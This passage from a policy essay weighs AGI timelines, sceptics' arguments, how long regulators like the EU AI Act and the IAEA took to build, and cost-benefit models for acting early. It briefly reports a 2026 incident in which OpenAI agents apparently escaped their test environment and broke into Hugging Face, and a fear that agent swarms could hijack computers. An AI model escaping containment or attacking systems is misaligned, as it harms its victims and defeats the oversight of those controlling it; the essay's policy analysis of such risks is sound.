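| 20 years | 21% | 50% | 11% |

Her median stays the same, but the chance she gives to AGI by 2039 quadruples. A government that would act on a 10% chance by 2039 should therefore build institutions under the less certain forecast, but not under the more certain one. For someone with a very early median, more uncertainty lowers the chance of AGI by 2039. If a company leader expects AGI in 2030 and widens his standard deviation from five years to ten, the chance he gives to AGI by 2039 falls from 96% to 82%.

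A sceptic who wants to move the median later needs a reason to think that forecasters err mainly in one direction. One serious reason is that the dates that proved too early were for AGI itself, while the forecasts that proved too cautious were mostly for benchmarks. Both errors could continue, with AI passing every test earlier than forecast but still lacking general competence. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are evidence against this view, since customers presumably pay for usefulness. He could still be right about AGI if benchmarks fail to measure something that AGI requires.

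### Is something missing from present methods?

Sceptics make claims of very different strength about AGI. Some think present methods will not produce it, which leaves open that another method soon will. Others think nobody will build it by 2100, or that nobody ever can. Only the last two claims, if true, would make AGI unlikely this century, but people often cite the first as if it would too.

Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of current methods. He argues that language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things behave that would let them plan by predicting the results of their actions. He proposes a system that instead learns by observing the world and predicting its abstract features. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis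 says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence based on language models "complete BS" in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, takes a middle position, saying that today's models are strong in some areas but cannot yet truly innovate.

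Many researchers share some of this doubt. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers, and 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. As in the Cybernews poll, a respondent could doubt present methods and still expect AGI soon. The result's meaning also depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to include. Someone who regards reinforcement learning on long problems as a new method might say that developers have already moved beyond the approaches the survey asked about.

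Recent models do well on tests built to defeat memorisation, which they should not do if they could only repeat patterns from their training data. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the leading scores they list rose from 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Gemini 3 Pro. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another prominent critic, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but these results show no sign of that. A model that completes half of all twelve-hour software tasks must also be able to plan in some useful sense.

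High scores can mislead, though. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the test in training. They are unsure whether the ARC scores come from better abstract reasoning or from methods fitted to the puzzle format. The results are strong evidence against predictions that language models would never do a particular task, but weaker evidence against LeCun's general claim, because a critic can always apply it to tasks that no benchmark covers yet. A critic who does this repeatedly should lose some credibility, but the claim could still be true.

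Even LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that AGI needs targeted improvements to deep learning with dates from the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and the view that it needs a whole new paradigm with the 2050s or later. The LEAP experts' unconditional median is about 2057, so they seem to have allowed for much of this doubt already. Anyone who discounts their forecast again for the same doubt may be counting it twice.

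There is also a harsher version, on which present systems cannot even invent their own replacements, so that progress has to wait for a human idea. A simple model shows how much this would matter. Suppose AGI needs a breakthrough that has the same chance of coming in each year from 2026, with even odds that it comes within 30 years. Suppose also that developers then need ten years to turn it into AGI, about as long as it took to get from AlexNet in 2012 to ChatGPT in 2022. AGI by 2050 then requires the breakthrough by 2040:

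chance = 1 − 2^(−14/30) = 28%

There are 64 years in which to find the missing ingredient if AGI is to arrive by 2100, and the chance of finding it in that time is 77%. That chance would fall below 10% only if the search had even odds of taking more than about 420 years. A missing ingredient can therefore easily delay AGI by a decade or two, but to rule out AGI this century, a critic has to show that the ingredient is extraordinarily hard to find.

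### A proof that learning would take too long

Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to show something much stronger in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with an appropriate response. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds appropriately to new situations noticeably more often than chance.

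Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task, in its general form, is at least as hard as problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The computation grows so fast with the size of the situation that no realistic computer could finish it. For example, if every additional bit of description doubled the work, 300 more bits would multiply it by about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They accept that the mind may itself be a kind of computation, so they do not claim that AGI is impossible in principle. But they conclude that nobody can feasibly produce it by learning from data, and that the systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys".

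Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how responses relate to situations. The learner in the proof has to cope with any pattern, including patterns so scrambled that they look random, whereas human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of regularity. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for the built-in tendencies that help a given learning system find some patterns more easily than others.

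Similarly, finding the shortest route through a long list of towns is intractable in general, but delivery companies routinely plan very good routes because real maps are easier than the worst cases.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. Almost nothing in the proof is specific to people, so the same reasoning would appear to show that machines cannot learn to recognise speech, which they do well. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning cannot feasibly do even noticeably better than chance, but language models already give appropriate answers far more often than random text would. Someone may find a narrower proof about some human ability, but this one is not a good reason to change a forecast much.

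### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible. They start from the claim that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems constantly exchange energy with their surroundings, change their own structure and behave differently in each new context. They hold that no mathematics can model a system like this well enough to reproduce what it does. Since a computer can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer can have general intelligence.

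Even if they are right about brains, a machine need not model a brain to do a person's work. AGI, as defined here, requires performance at the level of skilled people, and very different mechanisms can achieve the same performance. Perfect prediction isn't necessary either. Meteorologists cannot calculate the exact state of the atmosphere three weeks ahead, but tomorrow's forecast is still useful. A patient is also a complex system, and a good nurse can manage the patient's care without any equations.

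Landgrebe and Smith could answer that approximation fails in open-ended human work, because each conversation can turn in a direction that no earlier data covered. In a 2019 paper they argued on these grounds that no machine could master human dialogue well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute chats picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a persona, as the human 73% of the time. A defender of the argument could fairly ask for a longer test. Still, machines now handle far more of the variety in human dialogue than the argument suggested they could, and building them did not require equations that describe a mind.

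### Abilities that never line up

Other critics object to forecasting an arrival date at all, because present systems have uneven abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work than colleagues without it on tasks within the model's range, but did substantially worse on tasks outside it. If abilities stay this uneven, critics say, "general intelligence" is not a single quantity whose arrival anyone could date. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might soon beat them in the rest, or the last 20% might take fifty years.

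The RAND researchers reply that a strict definition still works when abilities arrive unevenly. If AGI means matching experts at every task, it arrives when the last ability does. But a strict definition also makes AGI less likely by any given date. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 independently of the others. The chance of having all ten by then is 0.9^10, or 35%. Real abilities tend to advance together, which raises the figure, but a forecaster can still be confident about each ability and doubt that all ten will arrive by 2050.

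So unevenness is a good reason to expect strict AGI later than one would judging by the strongest systems. But dangerous abilities, such as breaking into power grids, can arrive well before AGI, so unevenness doesn't justify expecting them later too. A planner who takes the objection seriously should forecast these abilities separately, and may well find that some are more likely than AGI by 2050.

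### How much each argument could take away

Premise 1 of the case for building now is that there is an appreciable chance of AGI within governments' planning range. The table starts from the LEAP experts' implied chances of 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. It shows the chance that would remain if each argument were sound, and how confident a person would have to be in that argument to bring the chance by 2050 below 10%. For the argument about present methods, it uses the 30-year breakthrough model. For the learning proof, it uses Davidson's count of failed years with his central setting, which gives a generous estimate of the remaining chance, since the proof would rule out the leading method.

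| Argument | Conclusion | AGI by 2050 if sound | AGI by 2100 if sound | Confidence needed to get below 10% by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods lack something essential | Not by this method | 28% | 77% | Certainty would not be enough |
| Learning from data is intractable | Not by any method that learns from data | 6% | 17% | 88% |
| No mathematics can model a mind | Never | 0% | 0% | 75% |

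The table has no row for uneven abilities because they affect what a government should forecast more than how likely it is. If they meant that strict AGI would not arrive by 2050, premise 1 as worded would lose all 40 points, but a version about particular dangerous abilities would lose almost none.

The argument with the best evidence lowers the 2050 estimate by 12 percentage points and the 2100 estimate by three, and the panel has probably already accounted for some of that. The other two arguments could reduce both estimates to nearly zero, but their supporters have not answered the objections well enough to justify confidence anywhere near 75%. Someone who gives Landgrebe and Smith a 10% chance of being right should lower a 40% estimate to 36%.

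## How long regulatory institutions take to build

Premise 2 of the case for building now is that regulatory institutions take so long to set up that a government that waits for AGI to appear will have none ready. Setting one up means passing a law or agreeing a treaty, hiring people to apply it, and bringing its powers into use. These stages can overlap, and the slowest one differs from case to case.

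### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Member governments agreed their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament agreed its own in June 2023. ChatGPT had come out after the proposal, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had not covered. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

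The EU's AI Act changed very little when it entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. But the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, require a developer to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

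The Commission began hiring before the law was in place. It created an AI Office by its own decision in early 2024, moved officials into it and planned for about 140 staff. The member states were slower, and many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. Standards bodies were also late with the technical documents that set out how companies can comply when they sell "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. EU lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

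The EU's AI Act took five years and three months to go from proposal to working powers over general-purpose models. The last duties for high-risk systems will have taken more than seven years, if they are not postponed again. When the Parliament voted in June 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, with a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR had tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours before the Commission could fine any developer of general-purpose models.

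Some of the five-year delay was deliberate. The EU was writing one law for 27 countries and for uses as different as toys and border control, and it gave companies two years to adapt. A law that covered only a handful of frontier developers could do without most of that breadth and adaptation time. But the EU spent the other three years agreeing on the text.

### Nuclear inspection

Nuclear control is a closer precedent for an international AGI agency than EU regulation is, because it required agreement between rivals, while EU governments already share a parliament and a court.

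On 14 June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect it everywhere. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

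In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a weaker agency that would promote civil nuclear power and check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) entered into force on 29 July 1957, three years and seven months later. The EU took about as long to pass the AI Act, so a treaty between rivals need not take much longer than an EU law once the main powers want it. Most of the eleven years between Baruch's speech and the statute's entry into force passed before the main powers wanted such a treaty.

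At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency had hardly anything to inspect. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors and applied only to countries that agreed to them, often as a condition of buying equipment. Wider coverage required another treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The first inspection agreement under this treaty, with Finland, took effect in February 1972. That was nearly 26 years after the Baruch Plan, and Britain, France and China had also acquired nuclear weapons by then.

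Even with these powers, inspectors in practice checked only the sites that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA did not adopt a model agreement with wider rights of access until 1997.

In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Jerome Glenn, who leads a futures research group called the Millennium Project, cites the Cold War agreements as grounds for hope. He wants the UN General Assembly to discuss an observatory to track AGI research, a certification system, a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The nuclear case supports his claim that shared fear can bring rivals to agree, but its slow pace is discouraging. The nuclear agency took eleven years to open, and Glenn thinks AGI may arrive within five to ten.

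### Institutions built in a crisis

Governments can move much faster after a shock. President Bush signed the law creating the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The agency took over airport screening from the airlines the following February. Congress had given the TSA one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport, and the agency met that deadline by hiring more than 50,000 people.

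The United States set up domestic control of nuclear technology almost as quickly. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and a new civilian commission took over the country's nuclear plants on 1 January 1947. The Baruch Plan for international control had just failed at the United Nations.

| Institution | Starting point | Law or treaty in force | Staffed and open | Main powers usable |
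|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | 3 years 3 months | 3 years 2 months | 5 years 3 months |
| International nuclear inspection | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | 11 years | 11 years | 26 years |
| TSA | Attacks, September 2001 | 10 weeks | 14 months | 5 months |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 12 months | 17 months | 17 months |

Both agencies that were set up quickly took over work that other people were already doing. The atomic commission inherited the staff and factories of the wartime bomb project. The TSA needed many screeners, but it could train them in weeks for a job that private contractors had done for decades. An agency to test frontier models would need far fewer staff, but most people with the skills already work for AI companies at salaries governments rarely match.

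Haste also made the TSA expensive and careless. The cost of its main recruitment contract rose from $104 million to $741 million in under a year. The agency put screeners to work before it had finished checking their backgrounds, and later dismissed more than a thousand of them. Congress had to give some airports an extra year to begin screening all checked baggage for explosives. The country got its screeners on time, so the trade-off may have been worth it for a simple and urgent job. Similar errors would do more damage at an agency whose staff handle the most dangerous AI models.

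Not every crisis produces an institution quickly. After the banking panic of 1907, the United States took seven years to open its central bank. Legislators tend to move fastest when a bill has already been drafted. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans, and by the following June Congress had required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933, and the Food and Drug Administration already existed to enforce it. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic expected a moment of strong political will to control the AI companies in 2025 or 2026, and warned that if no good plan was ready, people without the relevant expertise would write a poor one.

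The moment he predicted may have been July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier development. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack, and the state passed several AI safety laws that autumn. But the incident did not lead to a new US federal regulator. Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) recommends lobbying Congress and the president for a slowdown only if an incident about ten times as severe happens within six months.

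Capability milestones have prompted even less government action. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks designed to last for years, but that no single milestone dramatically changed policy. A government that plans to wait for warning signs may therefore ignore them when they arrive.

The sooner AGI arrives, the less a government can rely on a crisis to prompt it to build a regulator in time. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of an AI incident bad enough to move legislators but mild enough to leave time for a response, and that a rushed agency takes two years to be ready. If AGI arrives in 2030, the incident has to happen by 2028, which has a 1 − 0.9², or 19%, chance. The chance of an incident early enough rises to 69% if AGI arrives in 2039 and 90% if it arrives in 2050. The 10% is invented, but at any constant rate, waiting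 for a crisis is least likely to work when AGI comes soon.

### A lead time of 13 years

Suppose an AGI regulator takes 13 years to build, about twice as long as the slowest part of the AI Act and half as long as nuclear inspection took. A government that begins in 2026 would finish in 2039, and one that begins in 2037 would finish in 2050. The median answers of the LEAP expert panel imply a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050, so waiting eleven years would double the chance that AGI arrives before the regulator is ready.

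| When AGI arrives | Chance | Regulator begun in 2026 | Regulator begun in 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | Late | Late |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | Ready | Late |
| After 2050, or never | 60% | Ready | Ready or not needed |

Starting early makes a difference only in the middle row, so p in the simple rule for when to build should be that row's probability, 20%. A government that waits has a 40% chance of being caught out, but half of that is the chance of being caught out whatever it does. If being late is three times as harmful as building too early, the rule is to build when p is above 25%. A p of 20% is therefore too low to justify starting now, though mistakenly using 40% would justify it.

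That undervalues the early start, because a half-built institution is worth something. If AGI arrived in 2036, ten years into the work, the government would probably have a law and some expert staff, even if it could not yet fine anyone. The EU's AI Office was working more than two years before its main powers began. If the ten years' work were worth half as much as a finished regulator, part of the 20% in the top row would also count in favour of starting, and the early start might pass the test after all.

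Shorter lead times change the answer much more. A government that accepts a 20% risk has to be ready by 2039. If it could build as fast as the TSA, it could start as late as 2038, and at the pace of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, as late as 2034. At the pace of comprehensive nuclear inspection, it should have started in 2013. A government can therefore gain as much by shortening the work as by starting it early, for example by drafting the law and recruiting specialists before it decides whether to create the agency. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments can wait to see the effects on jobs before they spend money on unemployment insurance and retraining, but that creating these programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work.

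### If AGI comes before anything is ready

As the top row of the table shows, an institution begun now will still be late if AGI comes early enough, and the effort might have gone into something quicker. This is an objection to the whole argument, and recent news strengthens it. The modest update for the findings at Anthropic raises the chance of AGI by 2039 from 20% to 27% and lowers the chance that it comes between 2040 and 2050 from 20% to 18%. This makes a 13-year project a little less useful and a two-year project more useful.

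Sarma and colleagues admit that no single reading of the evidence supports their whole agenda, and that on the shortest timelines many of their proposed preparations "may not mature in time". They urge governments to hurry and advise prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. Urgency helps more with tasks that extra money and attention can shorten, such as recruiting a team of evaluators, than with a treaty that two governments don't want to sign.

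Jurkovic takes the objection further. On 13 November 2026 he wrote that the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be early 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. His main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. He argues that if AI will automate most AI research in 2027 and the leading company has not learned to make its systems safe, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most people without technical training who work on AI safety are pursuing plans that cannot produce results that soon.

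He recommends three quick routes for them: persuading the companies to slow down without government involvement, persuading California to order a slowdown by law or executive order, and, if a much worse incident happens, going through the federal government. Technical researchers outside the companies should prepare for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power.

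California might act within a year. Wiblin describes proposals from its governor that go to the state legislature, which is due back on 7 December 2026. A federal law would be harder to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate, and in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a strong AI law, an override would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

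Jurkovic's argument is sound if his dates are right, but he has changed them twice. In 2024 he expected AGI in 2027, defining it as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029, explaining in an update to the older post that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. On 17 November he moved it back to around the end of 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but no government could redirect a regulator every nine months to follow him. A movement that gave up all slower work in November 2026 would be badly placed if the February forecast proved more accurate.

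Mowshowitz draws a more cautious conclusion from the same news. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence cannot come in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later arrival. For a government, this means funding both quick and slow measures. The quick ones cover the top row of the table and the slow ones cover the middle row, and LEAP's experts consider these two outcomes about equally likely.

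### Slowing the technology instead

If governments cannot have institutions ready sooner, AI companies could try to delay AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that he thought the Hugging Face attack would have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

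Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps with very different lead times. A company can take the first alone by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step at once. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments,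 including some way to verify compliance, and the nuclear precedent for this is not encouraging.

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that development needs to slow down. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, and said the companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the technology. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written a few days before the essay appeared that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

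Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, disagreed. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. President Trump also refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump's refusal matters most for the plan, because the second step partly depends on the American government and the third cannot happen without it.

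David Sacks and others questioned Amodei's motives, with some grounds, since a coordinated slowdown suits whoever is ahead when it starts, and Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead. Huang has an obvious interest in opposing a slowdown, because it could reduce chip sales. Neither man's interest shows that he is wrong about the danger. After METR's November report, The Indian Express found AI safety researchers making a more relevant criticism, that Anthropic was contradicting itself by warning about the acceleration while helping to cause it.

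Competition is the usual explanation for that kind of behaviour. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This is a serious weakness in Jurkovic's first route, which relies on companies to act without government enforcement.

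Outside evaluators can start work quickly. METR's staff published their findings after eleven weeks at Anthropic. But they had no legal powers, so Anthropic could deny a few of their data requests and redact their report. A government would have to pass a law before it could give an inspector the right to see and publish the evidence, or set a binding limit on the pace of research.

Legislators and AI companies' employees have each asked the other side for safety measures that are missing. On 4 September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, including Bores and Gounardes, asked the frontier companies to set up a safety framework, saying AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. In July, 1,224 employees of those companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which they said the world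 lacked. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that the employees wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

Pacing AI research takes time to prepare. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and encouraging companies that cross one to move resources to safer work. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. But they say their strategy will be impossible without preparation now, because somebody has to define the thresholds and measure what is happening inside the companies.

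The value of Amodei's extra year or two depends on one's timeline. If LEAP's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly across the years, a two-year delay lowers it to about 17%, which hardly helps a 13-year project. For someone who shares Jurkovic's November forecast, the same delay moves the median arrival date from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. Two years would be enough to staff an agency as quickly as the TSA, if the law creating it passed within months, but the EU needed longer than that to agree on the text of the AI Act.

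## Whether being late costs more than being early

Premise 3 of the case for building now is that being late does much more harm than being early. The larger the ratio between the two harms, the less likely AGI has to be before a government should act. Nobody has measured that ratio, because AGI has not arrived yet, but it is possible to work out what it depends on.

### What each mistake costs

Sarma and colleagues compare preparing too late with preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and a government has not prepared, companies could release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators would have to improvise, and the country could fall behind rivals that had planned better. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for evaluators, technical staff and monitoring, but it could use them all on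 existing AI in the meantime.

Regulating early has drawbacks too. Money spent on a speculative scenario cannot be spent on present problems. Compliance costs also favour large companies. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but half at one that earns $10 million. Barriers to open-source development could leave a few laboratories in control of the technology, and a clumsy rule could stop people from using AI to defend their own computer networks. Some researchers would not start projects they expected a regulator to block.

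The RAND researchers add that people tend to overlook the harms of too much caution. Ministers are blamed for attacks they fail to prevent, but not for medicines that no company tried to develop. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a rare attempt to measure such a loss. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, so the social loss could be smaller than the 35% fall suggests.

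People who want to prepare early mostly count the cost of staff and monitoring, while their critics mostly count the cost of rules that companies must obey. Both could be right, in which case a government could hire the staff now and delay the rules. The RAND researchers lean this way. They think being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would cost substantially more than building the means to evaluate AI before they are needed, though they give no figures.

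### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. People who want governments to wait often appeal to it, but it can also be a reason to start early.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to run in a few giant data centres or on ordinary computers. Licensing data centres would work in the first case and holding developers liable would work in the second. Each scheme costs $10 billion. The right one prevents $30 billion of harm and the wrong one prevents nothing. A government that picks a scheme today gains $5 billion on average (half of 30, minus 10). If it could wait until it knew which kind of AGI was coming, it would gain $20 billion.

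But a government that waits may run out of time. If it has no experts, no draft laws and no power to demand information, it might have only a 20% chance of acting in time, and waiting would be worth $4 billion. Suppose spending $2 billion on preparation now would raise that chance to 80%. Preparing and then waiting would be worth $14 billion (80% of $20 billion, minus $2 billion), far more than either picking a scheme today or waiting unprepared.

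A government can therefore keep its choice of rules open by waiting, as long as it builds the capacity to act on whichever rules it chooses. The example depends on the preparation being useful for both schemes. Hiring experts who understood only data centres would be closer to choosing the first scheme.

### The chance of a usable warning

A small illustrative model shows how much the case for building early depends on what happens if a government waits. Let K be the cost of building an institution, D the harm it would prevent, and p the probability that the harm would occur without it. If the government waits, it gets a usable warning with probability w, meaning that officials notice the warning, act on it and finish the institution before the harm occurs.

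Building now costs K whatever happens. A government that waits pays K only if the harm threatens and a warning comes, which has probability pw. It suffers D if the harm threatens and no usable warning comes, which has probability p(1 − w). Building now is therefore better when

K < pwK + p(1 − w)D

or, rearranged,

D/K > (1 − pw) / (p(1 − w))

The table shows how many times larger than the cost the harm has to be.

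| Chance that the harm threatens (p) | No chance of a warning | w = 50% | w = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 41 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 4 | 16 |

The probability p is the chance that AGI arrives and causes harm the institution could have prevented. This is lower than the chance of AGI arriving, because AGI might not cause such harm. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, as the LEAP experts' answers imply, and a 50% chance of causing preventable harm if it does, p is 20%.

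People who disagree about building early often argue about when AGI will arrive, but whether they expect a warning matters just as much. Suppose one official puts the probability of harm at 10% and expects no warning, while another puts it at 40% and is 90% sure of a warning. The first should build now if the harm would be more than 10 times the cost of building. The second, despite thinking the harm is four times as likely, should build now only if it would be more than 16 times the cost.

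The date also affects w, since an earlier arrival leaves less time for a warning. In the earlier example of waiting for a crisis, w was 19% if AGI arrives in 2030, 69% if in 2039 and 90% if in 2050. With p at 20%, the harm would have to be about 6, 14 and 41 times the cost, respectively.

Those figures assume that legislators respond to every serious incident, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests they may not. If they respond to only half, w for an arrival in 2050 falls from 90% to 68%, and the threshold falls from 41 to 13. Anyone who wants to wait for a warning should therefore explain why governments would act on the next one.

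Governments can also raise w, the probability of a warning, by improving monitoring. That weakens the case for building other regulatory institutions early. A government that funds good evaluators and decides in advance how to respond to their findings could reasonably postpone creating a large agency.

In the model so far, the institution prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, whenever the government builds it, the harm must be twice as large to justify building early, so every number in the table doubles. Building early looks much worse if only the early version is flawed. Suppose an agency designed today would prevent 40% of the harm, one designed after a warning would prevent all of it, and w is 50%. Waiting then avoids 50% of the expected harm and building now avoids 40%, so building now would not be the better choice however large the harm.

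This result holds only if the government cannot replace its first design. If it can pay K again for a better agency when the warning comes, the early agency is still useful when no warning comes. In that case, if the early agency prevents a share s of the harm, building now is better when D/K exceeds 1/(ps(1 − w)), which is 25 when p is 20%, s is 40% and w is 50%. Being able to replace a bad early design can therefore matter more than getting the design right.

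### Learning by waiting or by using

In the model, a warning either comes or doesn't. Economists have studied where such information comes from, and their findings can reverse the advice drawn from the model.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that one is coming starts at 20%, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. By the paper's formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

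They conclude that society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In their example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly partly because, in their model, a more capable technology also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also means that most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it.

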